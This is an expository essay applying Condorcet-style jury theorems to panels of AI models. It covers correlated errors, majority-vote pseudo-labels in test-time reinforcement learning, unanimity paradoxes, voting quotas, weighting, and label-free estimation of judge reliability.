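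Liu builds a similar model to predict a panel's accuracy from its members' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and the tendency of wrong answers to match. Across seven tests, the predictions were off by 2.8 points on average. Measuring these quantities for a new kind of question takes a few hundred questions with known answers. The predictions were too high on the hardest problems. For AIME 2025, for example, the predicted accuracy was 53 percent and the true figure was 43. Liu suggests that this is because assigning each problem a single level of difficulty is too simple. Another possible reason is that the formula counts every tie as correct, even when four models give four different answers, and such ties are most common on hard problems.

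Voting can't correct an answer when the whole panel gives the same wrong one. Liu found this on almost none of the competition problems, 3 percent of GPQA and 14 percent of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question. The GPQA scores look too low for such strong models, since a much smaller Qwen model did about as well on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions in Bahuguna's study of self-consistency. Strict grading may be one reason. Liu examined the six GPQA questions that the whole panel missed and found that two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format.

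The jury's gain could also have come from adding better models rather than from voting, because self-consistency sampled only Qwen. To check, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from each of those models, keeping average accuracy equal. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points, so mixing models does not always help. Liu also acknowledges that a vote does not beat the panel's strongest member when the members differ greatly in accuracy.

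### Average member, best member or independent ideal

These findings conflict less than the studies' titles and conclusions suggest. The table compares them using the same measures and adds the three council-meeting classifiers described earlier. The average for the judges, and the average and independent figures for the legal panel, are calculated from the individual models' accuracies.

| Panel | Average member | Best member | Majority | If independent |
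|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges on MNLI (Kohli) | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94% |
| Fifteen models on Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 75% | 90.5% | 84.3% | above 98% |
| Three trading advisers (Zhang) | 60.1% | not reported | 59.9% | 64.9% |
| Three council-meeting classifiers | 85.5% | 86.7% | 87.7% | 94.3% |

The majority beats the average member in three of the four panels and equals it in the other. It clearly loses to the best member only in the legal panel, where the members were most unequal, but in every panel it is well below the accuracy expected if members erred independently. Kohli attributes the favourable 2024 result for panels of judges to Verga and colleagues comparing panels with the average judge, which a panel beats easily. This explanation fits poorly with Kohli's other description of the result, that small models together outperformed single large judges,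 because a large judge from outside the panel is neither its average nor its best member. Liu instead mainly compares the jury with repeated samples of one particular member.

A company that has tested its models on similar questions, and so can identify the best one, should compare the vote with that model. Otherwise, it should compare the vote with the average member. The independent ideal, which no one can choose as an option, shows how much a company could gain by finding models that fail on different questions.

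Comparing a panel with its best member slightly favors the member when researchers use the same questions to identify that member. If nine judges all had a true accuracy of 70 percent and an error correlation of 0.39, the top scorer on 1,000 items would still beat the average by about 1.7 points through luck. Luck could therefore explain a sizeable part of the best judge's 4.3-point lead over the average on MNLI, but not Gemini's 16-point lead on Colombian law.

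### Training on the majority's answers

Developers can also use a model's majority answers to train it, without supplying the correct answers themselves. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, a model answers each question 64 times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. Each response earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise. Training makes rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model then votes again.

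After this training, the accuracy of a single response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. A single response from the trained model was right more often than a majority vote among the original model's responses. On MATH-500, the method worked almost as well as training on the true answers, and training on one mathematics test improved results on others. On GPQA, however, accuracy fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. The method also helped less on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 percentage points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

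Some of these gains may have little to do with better reasoning. On the easiest level, the smaller model's responses shrank from about 2,300 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 600. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the original model may have lost many points because its long responses were cut off.

Zuo and colleagues explain why wrong labels from a majority vote need not ruin training. On AIME 2024, the majority's answer was right on only 37 percent of questions at the start, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0. But the incorrect rewards matter most. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10 percent of the time, one wrong answer 17 percent of the time, and a wide scatter of other wrong answers the rest of the time. If the common wrong answer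 becomes the label, 73 percent of rewards are correct, but every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer and every correct answer receives 0. Training on that question then pushes the model towards the common wrong answer.

Jury theorems predict where this leads. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability that the label for a yes-or-no question is wrong as

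$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

Here *B* is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *V* is the probability that the sampled majority differs from that answer. More samples shrink *V* towards zero, so the share of wrong labels approaches the share of hard questions, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem. Wang and colleagues add that a model cannot in general detect the hard questions without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks like a confident right one.

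Repeated training makes the pattern stronger. As a toy model, suppose each round changes the model's competence on a question to the accuracy that a majority of three samples had before the round. Competence 0.6 then rises to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90 over four rounds, while competence 0.4 falls to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10. If 70 percent of questions start at 0.6 and the rest at 0.4, average accuracy rises from 54 to 66 percent over those rounds and approaches 70 percent with more training. The average improves steadily even as the model becomes almost certain to fail on 30 percent of the questions.

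Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar by following individual problems during training. Across three small models and two mathematics tests, only 0.7 percent of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6 percent. Most of the overall gain came from problems the models could already solve and now solved more consistently. On problems that ended badly, the correct answer often won the vote early in training and then disappeared. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, it won about 58 percent of early votes on such problems and almost none in the final third of training. Problems that had declined rarely recovered.

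The damage depended on the model's starting ability. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 54 percent of problems for Llama, 14 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and under 1 percent for Qwen3-4B, which already answered most of them reliably. Llama's overall accuracy still rose from 44 to 52 percent. If the 54 and 52 percent figures describe the same stage of training, Llama must have averaged at least 11 percent accuracy on the problems where it got worse, even if it answered all the others perfectly.

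Later methods try to make the labels safer. According to *MS-TTRL (2026)*, many of them filter or weight labels by the model's confidence, but most still depend on how often the model gives each answer. Wang and colleagues make training more cautious when the vote is close, which reduces the harm from unlucky samples but doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. Lin and colleagues give less weight to labels on questions where the majority's answer keeps changing, keep a small reward for common minority answers, and often skip questions where the vote was once contested but has since settled. For Llama, this cut the share of declining problems from 60 to 28 percent and raised average accuracy on four tests from 24.1 to 29.2 percent. The method slows the loss of correct answers that the model still sometimes gives, so it cannot help with answers that the model never gives.

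Other models can supply such answers. Liu used agreement among different models to choose training examples for two smaller models, and this recovered most of the improvement that true answers would have produced. If the labeling models shared an error on a question, it would still get a wrong label, and the smaller model would learn the error.

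## What agreement among agents is evidence of

A company that lets agents delete files by majority vote sees the votes but doesn't know the correct answer. Condorcet's theorem gives the chance, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right. After the vote, the company needs the chance that this particular majority is right, which also depends on how the agents voted.

### The margin of a vote

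Suppose *h* voters choose answer A and *k* choose answer B. The voters are independent, each has competence *p* whichever answer is correct, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. If A is correct, *h* voters are right and *k* are wrong, and the votes fall in exactly this way with probability $p^h(1-p)^k$. If B is correct, the probability is $p^k(1-p)^h$. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that A is correct are the ratio of the two:

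$$\frac{p^h(1-p)^k}{p^k(1-p)^h} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}$$

Each vote for B cancels one vote for A, so only the lead *d* = *h* − *k* matters, whatever the size of the panel. Condorcet found this formula, and List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, illustrates it with two juries, one voting 12 to 0 and the other 507 to 493. The larger jury is almost evenly divided, but its verdict is more likely to be right because its lead is 14 votes rather than 12. With competence 0.6, the probability is 99.7 percent for the larger jury and 99.2 percent for the smaller. List concludes that a court seeking a given level of certainty should require a fixed lead rather than a fixed proportion such as ten votes in twelve.

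Seeing the votes can also lower confidence in the majority. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, the majority of 14 independent advisers with competence 0.7 is right 93.8 percent of the time. If the vote is 8 to 6, the probability that the majority is right falls to 84.5 percent, the same as if only two advisers had voted and agreed.

List generalises Condorcet's formula to answers that are not equally likely beforehand by multiplying the formula's odds by the prior odds. Suppose 5 percent of proposed deletions are unsafe, and three agents with competence 0.9 vote 2 to 1 that a deletion is unsafe. The odds that it is unsafe are then 9 × 5/95, or about 1 to 2, so it is still probably safe. A unanimous vote would raise the probability that it is unsafe to 97 percent.

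The lead alone no longer determines how likely the majority is to be right if voters recognise one answer more easily than the other. Suppose each agent votes "safe" on 90 percent of safe folders and on 40 percent of unsafe ones, and half of all folders are safe. A 2 to 0 vote for "safe" is then right with probability 84 percent, but an 8 to 6 vote for "safe" is right with probability only 1.4 percent. Fourteen agents would cast an average of 12.6 "safe" votes for a safe folder and 5.6 for an unsafe one, and eight is closer to 5.6.

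### The paradox of unanimity

The formula makes unanimity in a large panel almost conclusive. If ten voters with competence 0.9 all agree, the odds that they are right are about 3.5 billion to one. Now suppose that on 1 percent of questions a common cause, such as a corrupted log file, makes every voter wrong, while on the rest the voters are independent as before. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{unanimous}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.9^n}{0.99 \times 0.9^n + 0.99 \times 0.1^n + 0.01}$$

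| Voters | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 44 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the vote is unanimous | 1 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a unanimous vote is right | 0.89 | 0.985 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.003 |

The first few voters help because they make it unlikely that everyone is wrong by accident. But each new voter also multiplies by 0.9 the chance that a working panel is unanimously right, whereas a corrupted log always produces unanimity. From the fourth voter on, this second effect is larger. After 30 unanimous votes, the probability that the log is corrupted has risen from 1 percent to 19 percent.

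In this example, the majority's accuracy rises from 96 percent with three voters to 99 percent with thirty. Only unanimous decisions become less trustworthy as the panel grows, and they also become rare. This is a reason not to require unanimity from a large panel. Requiring all thirty agents to approve a deletion would block about 96 percent of safe deletions but still let through 1 percent of unsafe ones, about as many as a simple majority would.

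*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in police identity parades, where witnesses try to pick out the culprit from a line of people. It uses figures from earlier experiments, in which witnesses identified a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. It assumes that 1 percent of parades are biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description, and that each witness at a biased parade picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If half of all suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at 94 percent with three unanimous witnesses and is down to 52 percent with thirteen. As more witnesses agree, the probability of guilt falls towards 50 percent, rather than towards zero as in the corrupted log example, because a biased parade makes the witnesses uninformative but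 not systematically wrong.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted any defendant whom all 23 judges found guilty. They argue that the rule had a sound statistical basis, though the reason they quote from the Talmud is that a sentence must wait until the next day in case someone finds new points for the defence. The two reasons are compatible, since a court with no dissenter may have overlooked something.

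Repeated computations can fail together too. Cryptographic software often checks whether a number is prime with the Rabin–Miller test, each run of which wrongly accepts a non-prime number with probability at most one quarter. In theory, 64 runs reduce that probability to at most 2<sup>−128</sup>. But all the runs use the same program in the same memory, and a memory error could make that program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the probability of such an error at about 2.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> after a month without a restart. This probability is more than 2<sup>80</sup> times the theoretical bound, and further runs do not reduce it.

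In a large panel, each added voter makes unanimity weaker evidence only if the common cause makes voters agree on the wrong answer more reliably than competence makes them agree on the right one. If a corrupted log made each voter wrong with probability 0.8, and each were otherwise right with probability 0.9, unanimity would become stronger evidence as the panel grew. If the two probabilities were equal, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's simplest theorem, confidence in a unanimous vote would level off at 99 percent.

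The value of a lone dissenter depends on the same assumption. If the failure makes everyone wrong, one dissenting vote among thirty rules it out, raising the probability that the majority is right from 81 percent to nearly 100. If the failure leaves each voter a 5 percent chance of being right, a unanimous vote is right with probability 95 percent and a 29-to-1 vote with probability 98 percent. A company would seldom know which case it faces.

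### Unanimous errors in practice

AI models do fail together at about the assumed rate. On 4 of the 198 science questions in Liu's study, or 2 percent, the whole panel was genuinely wrong, each time because the models shared a convention or a rule of thumb, such as reporting the heat of a reaction per mole. The rate can be much higher on harder or more ambiguous material. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time, whereas under the margin formula nine independent judges of the same accuracy would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time.

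Agreement among repeated answers from one model can be even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, with 50 samples per question. On four-option science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77 percent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its answers were less consistent. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the answers it gave at least 40 times out of 50 were wrong in 28 percent of cases.

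On 28 percent of the questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 got a consistent wrong answer, even though they had written their own prompts. Part of the consistency came from the model favoring answer options in certain positions. These are older models, and a stronger one would be wrong less often. Still, answers with more agreement tended to be right more often in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test that Ding compared.

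Asking a model from another company removes only some of these errors. In an exploratory check, Ding found that the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than chance would predict. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) therefore proposes giving less weight to agreement between AI judges whose errors are correlated. When researchers use the judges to select examples, this lowers the ranking of examples whose support comes from such near-duplicate judges.

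### Too little dissent

Whether unanimity is suspicious depends on how often it should occur. Sasahara and colleagues calculate this for independent voters of equal competence. They call a panel visibly split if each side has at least two votes, since a single voter's mistake cannot explain such a split. That leaves four ways not to be split, in which zero, one, all or all but one of the *n* voters are right. Subtracting their probabilities from 1, with *q* = 1 − *p*, gives

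$$P(\text{split}) = 1 - q^{\,n-1}(np+q) - p^{\,n-1}(nq+p)$$

for panels of four or more. The last column of the table gives the smallest panel for which a split is at least as likely as a correct majority, with a fair coin breaking ties.

| Competence | Split, 6 voters | Split, 14 voters | Split, 30 voters | Split overtakes correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 73% | 99% | above 99.9% | at 6 voters |
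| 0.7 | 57% | 95% | above 99.9% | at 14 voters |
| 0.8 | 34% | 80% | 99% | never |
| 0.9 | 11% | 42% | 82% | never |

Even an ideal panel therefore looks divided once it is large enough. As the panel grows, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like $(2\sqrt{pq})^n$, and the chance of near-unanimity roughly like $p^n$. The two rates are equal when *p* = 4*q*, which gives the boundary at a competence of 0.8. Below that, near-unanimity disappears faster than wrong majorities do. The boundary is little help in deciding when to trust a vote, because a panel can be split and still be right. A panel of 14 voters with competence 0.7 is both split and right 89 percent of the time.

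The formula is more useful as a baseline. If a panel splits less often than independent voters would, its members may be making the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a dissent deficit. In their simulations of 14 advisers with competence 0.7, the split rate falls from 95 percent under independence to about 82 percent at a latent correlation of 0.2 and 63 percent at 0.5. The chance that all 14 are wrong rises from one in 20 million under independence to one in 2,000 at 0.2 and one in 66 at 0.5.

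Zhang's three trading advisers disagreed in about 4 percent of cases. Three independent advisers with competence 0.6 would disagree in 72 percent.

Most deficits in the split rate need more careful interpretation, because easy questions also produce agreement. If competence is 0.89 on half of all questions and 0.51 on the other half, it averages 0.7, but 14 advisers who vote independently on each question split only 73 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent if competence were 0.7 on every question. Sasahara and colleagues therefore advise grouping questions by difficulty before comparing split rates. They also advise using each adviser's own accuracy where it is known, since one weak adviser among strong ones may often dissent alone, which does not count as a split. The difficulty ratings should come from people, as Kohli's did, because ratings based on the models' own answers can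 hide shared errors.

A normal split rate does not prove independence either. Sasahara and colleagues describe four advisers who are all right in 50 percent of cases, all wrong in 10 percent, and split evenly in the other 40 percent. Their correlation is about 0.37, yet independent advisers of the same competence would split evenly in only 26 percent of cases.

The split rate also can't show whether voters lean toward the right answer or the wrong one, because the formula gives the same result when *p* and *q* are swapped. If the competence of 0.51 in the mixture of questions above becomes 0.49, the panel still splits 73 percent of the time, but its majority's accuracy approaches 50 percent instead of 100 as the panel grows.

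### How people read correlated advice

Economists call treating related sources as independent correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann documented it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to someone who combines their own judgement with an AI's. Overlap between the two reduces what the AI can add, and a person who ignores the overlap also counts the shared evidence twice. For example, if a person and an AI are independent and each right 70 percent of the time, they are right 84 percent of the time when they agree. If both rely on the same web page and always agree, they are right only 70 percent of the time.

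An experiment planned by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2020), in *Too Good to be True*, tests whether people notice when agreement is suspicious. Participants guess whether a hidden urn is red or blue after seeing three coloured balls. Normally each ball has a 60 percent chance of matching the urn. But if the urn is red, there is a 50 percent chance that all three balls are blue regardless. The best guess therefore changes with the number of blue balls:

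| Blue balls seen | Best guess | Chance that it is right | Chance of being right if one ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | 63% | 63% |
| 1 | blue | 57% | 43% |
| 2 | blue | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | red | 71% | 29% |

Drawing two blue balls is good evidence for blue, but drawing three is evidence for red. Over all possible draws, the best strategy is right 68 percent of the time. Always following the majority colour is right less than 49 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

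The plan called for 100 people in each of four individual versions and 300 people, in groups of three, in each of five group versions. The published study, *Too Good to Be True* (2026), reports that participants performed poorly overall and that groups differed only slightly from individuals in accuracy. Having more people interpret a panel's votes may therefore do little to prevent this mistake.

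Wishful thinking may make the error worse. In a 2022 experiment, Bolte and Fan found that people underestimate how strongly identical signals point to a common source, and do so more when the signals flatter them. The difference disappeared when the signals had no bearing on people's self-image. The difference was also too small to significantly distort their beliefs about their own performance on an intelligence test.

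People may also make the opposite mistake and distrust a panel because it is divided. Sasahara and colleagues suggest that people who often see splits may come to doubt majorities that are usually right, but they have not tested this. They cite a 2026 study by Tsuchiya and Baba in which a single dissenting AI adviser made people less likely to conform, while wider disagreement confused them.

AI agents face the same problem when they read one another's answers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model adopts a source's error more often when it already found that answer plausible. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the answer is right, because the model was already inclined towards the same mistake. Most of the models tested did seem sensitive to at least some kinds of dependence between sources.

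## What can correct an error that the agents share

A remedy for shared error can change how strongly the votes are correlated, how the system counts them, or how competent the agents are on the problems they tend to get wrong. In the earlier example, the agents judge proposed deletions with competence 0.7 on four fifths of questions and 0.3 on the hard fifth, so a very large panel is right 80 percent of the time. Their votes are already independent on each question, and on the hard questions that independence makes the majority more reliably wrong. A different counting rule helps only if votes on the hard questions differ detectably from votes on the others. Raising competence on the hard questions above one half would make the large panel almost always right.

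### Requiring more than a majority

A special majority, or quota, requires at least *k* of *n* votes for a decision, where *k* is more than half of *n*. Suppose each agent votes "safe" with probability 0.9 on safe folders and 0.7 on unsafe ones. A large panel deciding by simple majority approves both kinds. If approval requires 80 percent of the votes, the panel approves the safe folders and blocks the unsafe ones, even though each agent is more likely than not to vote "safe" on an unsafe folder.

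A quota can also cancel a shared shift in values. The agents that score harm 10 points too low, with noise of 10, would each allow an action exactly at the company's limit with probability 0.84, so a large panel of them applies the right limit if it requires 84 percent approval. Both repairs require someone to know the approval rates, and neither works if the agents approve safe and unsafe folders equally often.

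Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2011), in *Optimal jury design for homogeneous juries with correlated votes*, study how the effect of correlation depends on the quota when all jurors have the same competence *p* and every pair of votes has the same correlation. They prove that at one quota, the probability of a correct verdict does not depend on the correlation. More positive correlation makes a correct verdict less likely below that quota and more likely above it.

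This correlation-robust quota is easy to find if the votes have no dependence beyond that between pairs. Correlation makes two voters more often both right or both wrong, and less often split. Replacing a split pair with two right votes rescues the verdict when exactly *k* − 2 of the other voters are right. Replacing it with two wrong votes spoils the verdict when exactly *k* − 1 of the others are right. The two effects cancel when

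$$k = 1 + p(n-1)$$

For 11 voters with competence 0.7, that is eight votes. The table gives the probability of a correct verdict, up to the highest correlation this model allows for such a group:

| Votes needed | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (simple majority) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| 8 (correlation-robust) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 11 (unanimity) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

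The robust quota is a poor choice here because it reaches the correct verdict less often than a simple majority at every correlation in the table. Kaniovski and Zaigraev acknowledge that this can happen, and also that a simple majority can do worse than one juror. The quota is also only partly robust. If a wrong verdict also takes eight votes, its probability rises from 0.4 to 2.4 percent as the correlation increases from 0 to 0.1, because some cases that would have ended without a verdict now end with a wrong one.

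A better reason to change the quota is that the two possible mistakes differ in cost. Li and Hai choose the *k* that minimises

$$\text{loss} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{good}) + \kappa\, P(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad})$$

where κ is the odds that a proposal is bad, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept a bad proposal than to reject a good one. If 5 percent of deletions are unsafe and a wrong deletion costs 100 times as much as a wrong refusal, κ is about 5.3. Suppose five independent agents each approve 80 percent of good proposals and 25 percent of bad ones. Exactly three approvals are 2.3 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, and exactly four are 28 times as likely. The company should therefore require four. If κ were 1, three would be enough.

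Li and Hai tested this on their 28 models. They estimated approval rates and correlations from the odd-numbered items, used them to choose quotas for values of κ between 0.25 and 4, and measured the loss on the even-numbered items. On their scale, simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Quotas chosen as if the agents were independent lowered it to 52.50, and quotas that allowed for correlation lowered it to 50.77. Considering costs and approval rates therefore produced more than four fifths of the improvement, even though allowing for correlation changed the chosen quota in about 41 percent of cases.

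No quota removes the shared part of the error. In Li and Hai's model, where every agent has competence *p* and every pair has latent correlation ρ, the error of an unlimited majority is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With competence 0.8 and the latent correlation of about 0.6 that they measured between model families, the majority is still wrong 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single agent. The method also needs items with known answers. For code review, for example, Li and Hai altered programs and confirmed that the altered versions failed the official tests.

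### Weighting the votes

A company can give some agents more votes instead of changing how many votes a decision takes. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, by Shapley and Grofman, shows that when voters are independent, the best weight for a voter with competence *p* is log(*p*/(1−*p*)). An agent with competence 0.9 then gets a weight of 2.20, and one with competence 0.6 gets 0.41. In a panel of one strong agent and two weaker ones, the weaker two can no longer outvote the strong one, which raises the panel's accuracy from 79 to 90 percent. It would take six of the weaker agents to outvote it. But if those six were copies of one another, they should get only one agent's weight between them.

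Some ways of combining agents' votes are riskier than a weighted majority. Suppose nine agents work in three teams of three, each team votes, and the majority of teams decides. If all three members of one team are right but only one member of each other team is, the correct answer has five of the nine votes but loses by two teams to one. If this happened on every question, with chance deciding which agents were right, each agent would be right 5/9 of the time and the team vote would always be wrong. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, prove that such a failure is possible under any rule other than a weighted majority, provided the rule treats the two answers alike and never turns against an answer because it gained votes.

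They also show when a weighted majority is safe. A voter's effect is the difference between the group's chance of being right when that voter is right and when that voter is wrong. If all voters have competence *p*, no effect exceeds δ, and a correct decision requires a share *q* of the total weight, with *q* below *p*, then

$$P(\text{group correct}) \ge 1 - \frac{\delta\,p(1-p)}{p-q}$$

If competence is 0.7, effects are at most 0.1, and the group decides by simple majority, it is right at least 89.5 percent of the time. Shared causes make effects large, because one voter's being right is then a sign that the others are right too. For perfect copies, the effect is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

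### Estimating reliability from agreement

Weights require competences, and a company without known answers might try to infer them from how often its judges agree. This is possible if the judges' errors are independent. Judges *i* and *j* then agree with probability $a_{ij} = p_ip_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$, which rearranges to $2a_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$. With three judges, it follows that

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

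Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74 percent of questions, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. The right-hand side is 0.64, so 2*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. The three competences are therefore either 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) shows how the square root in a formula with the same plus-or-minus sign can reveal that the judges' errors were not independent. Accuracy on a finite test is always a fraction, so an irrational root rules out independence on that test. It does not show which of the two sets of competences is correct.

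Dawid and Skene's 1979 method extends the idea to many judges and several answers. It takes the majority's answers as a provisional key, estimates how often each judge gives one answer when the key has another, and uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer. It then repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If several judges share a mistake, the method treats their agreement as evidence of skill and gives them more weight. The method closed little of the gap in Kohli's panel of nine judges.

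*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the judges' shared mistakes from their shared knowledge. It assumes that the scores depend on hidden factors, which include an answer's true quality and confounders, such as its length, that sway many judges at once. It uses the covariances between judges' scores to separate direct links between particular judges from factors that affect many of them. One version, CARE-SVD, then uses only these pairwise relations. The other, CARE-Tensor, sorts judges into three roughly independent groups and studies how the groups' scores vary together. The method must still identify which factor is quality, and by default it picks the one behind the strongest shared variation.

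Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small models as judges on 12 tests. On all six tests with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the smallest average error. The largest reduction they report, 26.8 percent, is relative to taking the most common score. On the same test, it is only 9 percent relative to averaging. Four of the six tests with two possible answers show how much depends on the method's assumptions:

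| Accuracy | Majority | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Better of two summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| Better of two replies (PKU-BETTER) | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Preferred of two replies (SHP) | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority on all four, but the older method lost 15 points on one and CARE-SVD lost 8 on another. Without known answers, a company could not tell which method was doing well on its own questions.

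CARE can sometimes overrule a wrong majority. When the "answer" to a question was just the phrase "Thought process:", a majority of judges accepted it as correct 67 percent of the time, and CARE-Tensor never did. When the answer was just the word "Solution", the majority accepted it 56 percent of the time, and CARE-Tensor still accepted it 37 percent of the time.

### Why votes alone cannot show who is right

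The plus-or-minus sign reflects a limit on every method that uses only the votes. Suppose voters answer a set of yes-or-no questions and are right 70 percent of the time. If every correct answer were reversed and the votes stayed the same, the voters would be right 30 percent of the time. Any such method gives the same result in both cases, so if it identifies the correct answers in one, it gets every answer wrong in the other. More votes do not help, because they fit both cases equally well.

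Choosing between the worlds requires an assumption or outside information. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this for CARE and suggest that people rate a small set of examples when the strongest shared factor may not be quality. The usual assumption is that judges are right more often than wrong. *The Metanym Game* (2026), a test in which models grade one another, relies on a similar idea by weighting each judge by how much the others agree with it. As a result, the method treats a misunderstanding that the judges share as the truth, which the paper lists as a blind spot.

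Assuming that judges are usually right also fails to identify the hard questions, because the votes would still fit that assumption if the correct answers to some of the questions were reversed. A large panel of the deletion agents splits about 70 to 30 on every question. Those votes fit equally well whether the majority is always right or is wrong about one question in five. The agents' average competence is 0.7 in the first case and 0.62 in the second, so they are right more than half the time in both.

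A stronger assumption is that each judge is equally reliable on everything it judges. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) assumes a version of this, that a judge performs equally well whichever model it grades, to study when judges' scores can recover the true ranking of several models. Agents that share a weakness on one kind of question violate this sort of assumption.

### When agents read one another's answers

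Discussion before the vote might remove a shared error that counting votes cannot reveal. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011), in a talk on *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*, argue that deliberation can turn hard problems into easy ones and so raise the accuracy that a group approaches as it grows. Suppose three agents are voting on whether to delete a folder. Two have read a log that describes it as a duplicate, while the third has found that the other copy is damaged. Without discussion, they approve the deletion by two votes to one. If the third agent reports the damage first, all three can vote to keep the folder.

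However, when agents revise their answers after seeing one another's, their votes influence each other, and the common-cause theorems no longer apply directly. Holding the first answers fixed as another common cause would make separately cast final votes independent again, but the panel produced those answers, so adding an agent changes what every other agent reads. Jury theorems normally assume that a voter's competence does not depend on group size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this assumption because discussion can become less fruitful in a large group, and members may feel less responsible and make less effort.

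*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with plain voting. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests, either voting at once or first spending several rounds reading one another's answers and revising their own. With a Qwen model, a single agent averaged 72 percent, the best form of debate 74 percent and an immediate vote 77 percent. With a Llama model, the corresponding figures were 62, 70 and 72 percent. Lengthening the debate from two rounds to five lowered the average in five of six comparisons. Debate beat voting on some tests. On professional medicine questions, for example, every form of debate scored one or two points higher than voting with Qwen, though voting scored higher with Llama.

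Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts. An agent with six counts for the correct answer and four against gives the correct answer with probability 0.6. If it reads five answers from agents with the same belief, it adds on average three counts for the correct answer and two against. It then has 9 of 15 counts for the correct answer, which is still 0.6. A single debate may raise or lower that probability, but the average change is zero. In their tests, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round. So when a vote after debate is less accurate than an immediate vote, the likely reason is that debate has led the agents to make the same mistakes.

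This is weak evidence against Dietrich and Spiekermann's argument. The model counts the agents' answers but leaves out their reasons, which are how discussion is supposed to help. The agents were also copies of one AI model reading the same question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members who already know the same things and reason alike have little to gain from deliberation. A fairer test would give each agent a different part of the evidence.

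Copying can still help if enough of those being copied always hold the correct view. In Braha and de Aguiar (2025), *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, voters repeatedly copy a random contact, and some contacts never change their minds. These fixed contacts have the same effect as the starting balls in Pólya's urn. The majority of a very large group is therefore more accurate than a single voter if most of the fixed contacts are right, and less accurate if most are wrong.

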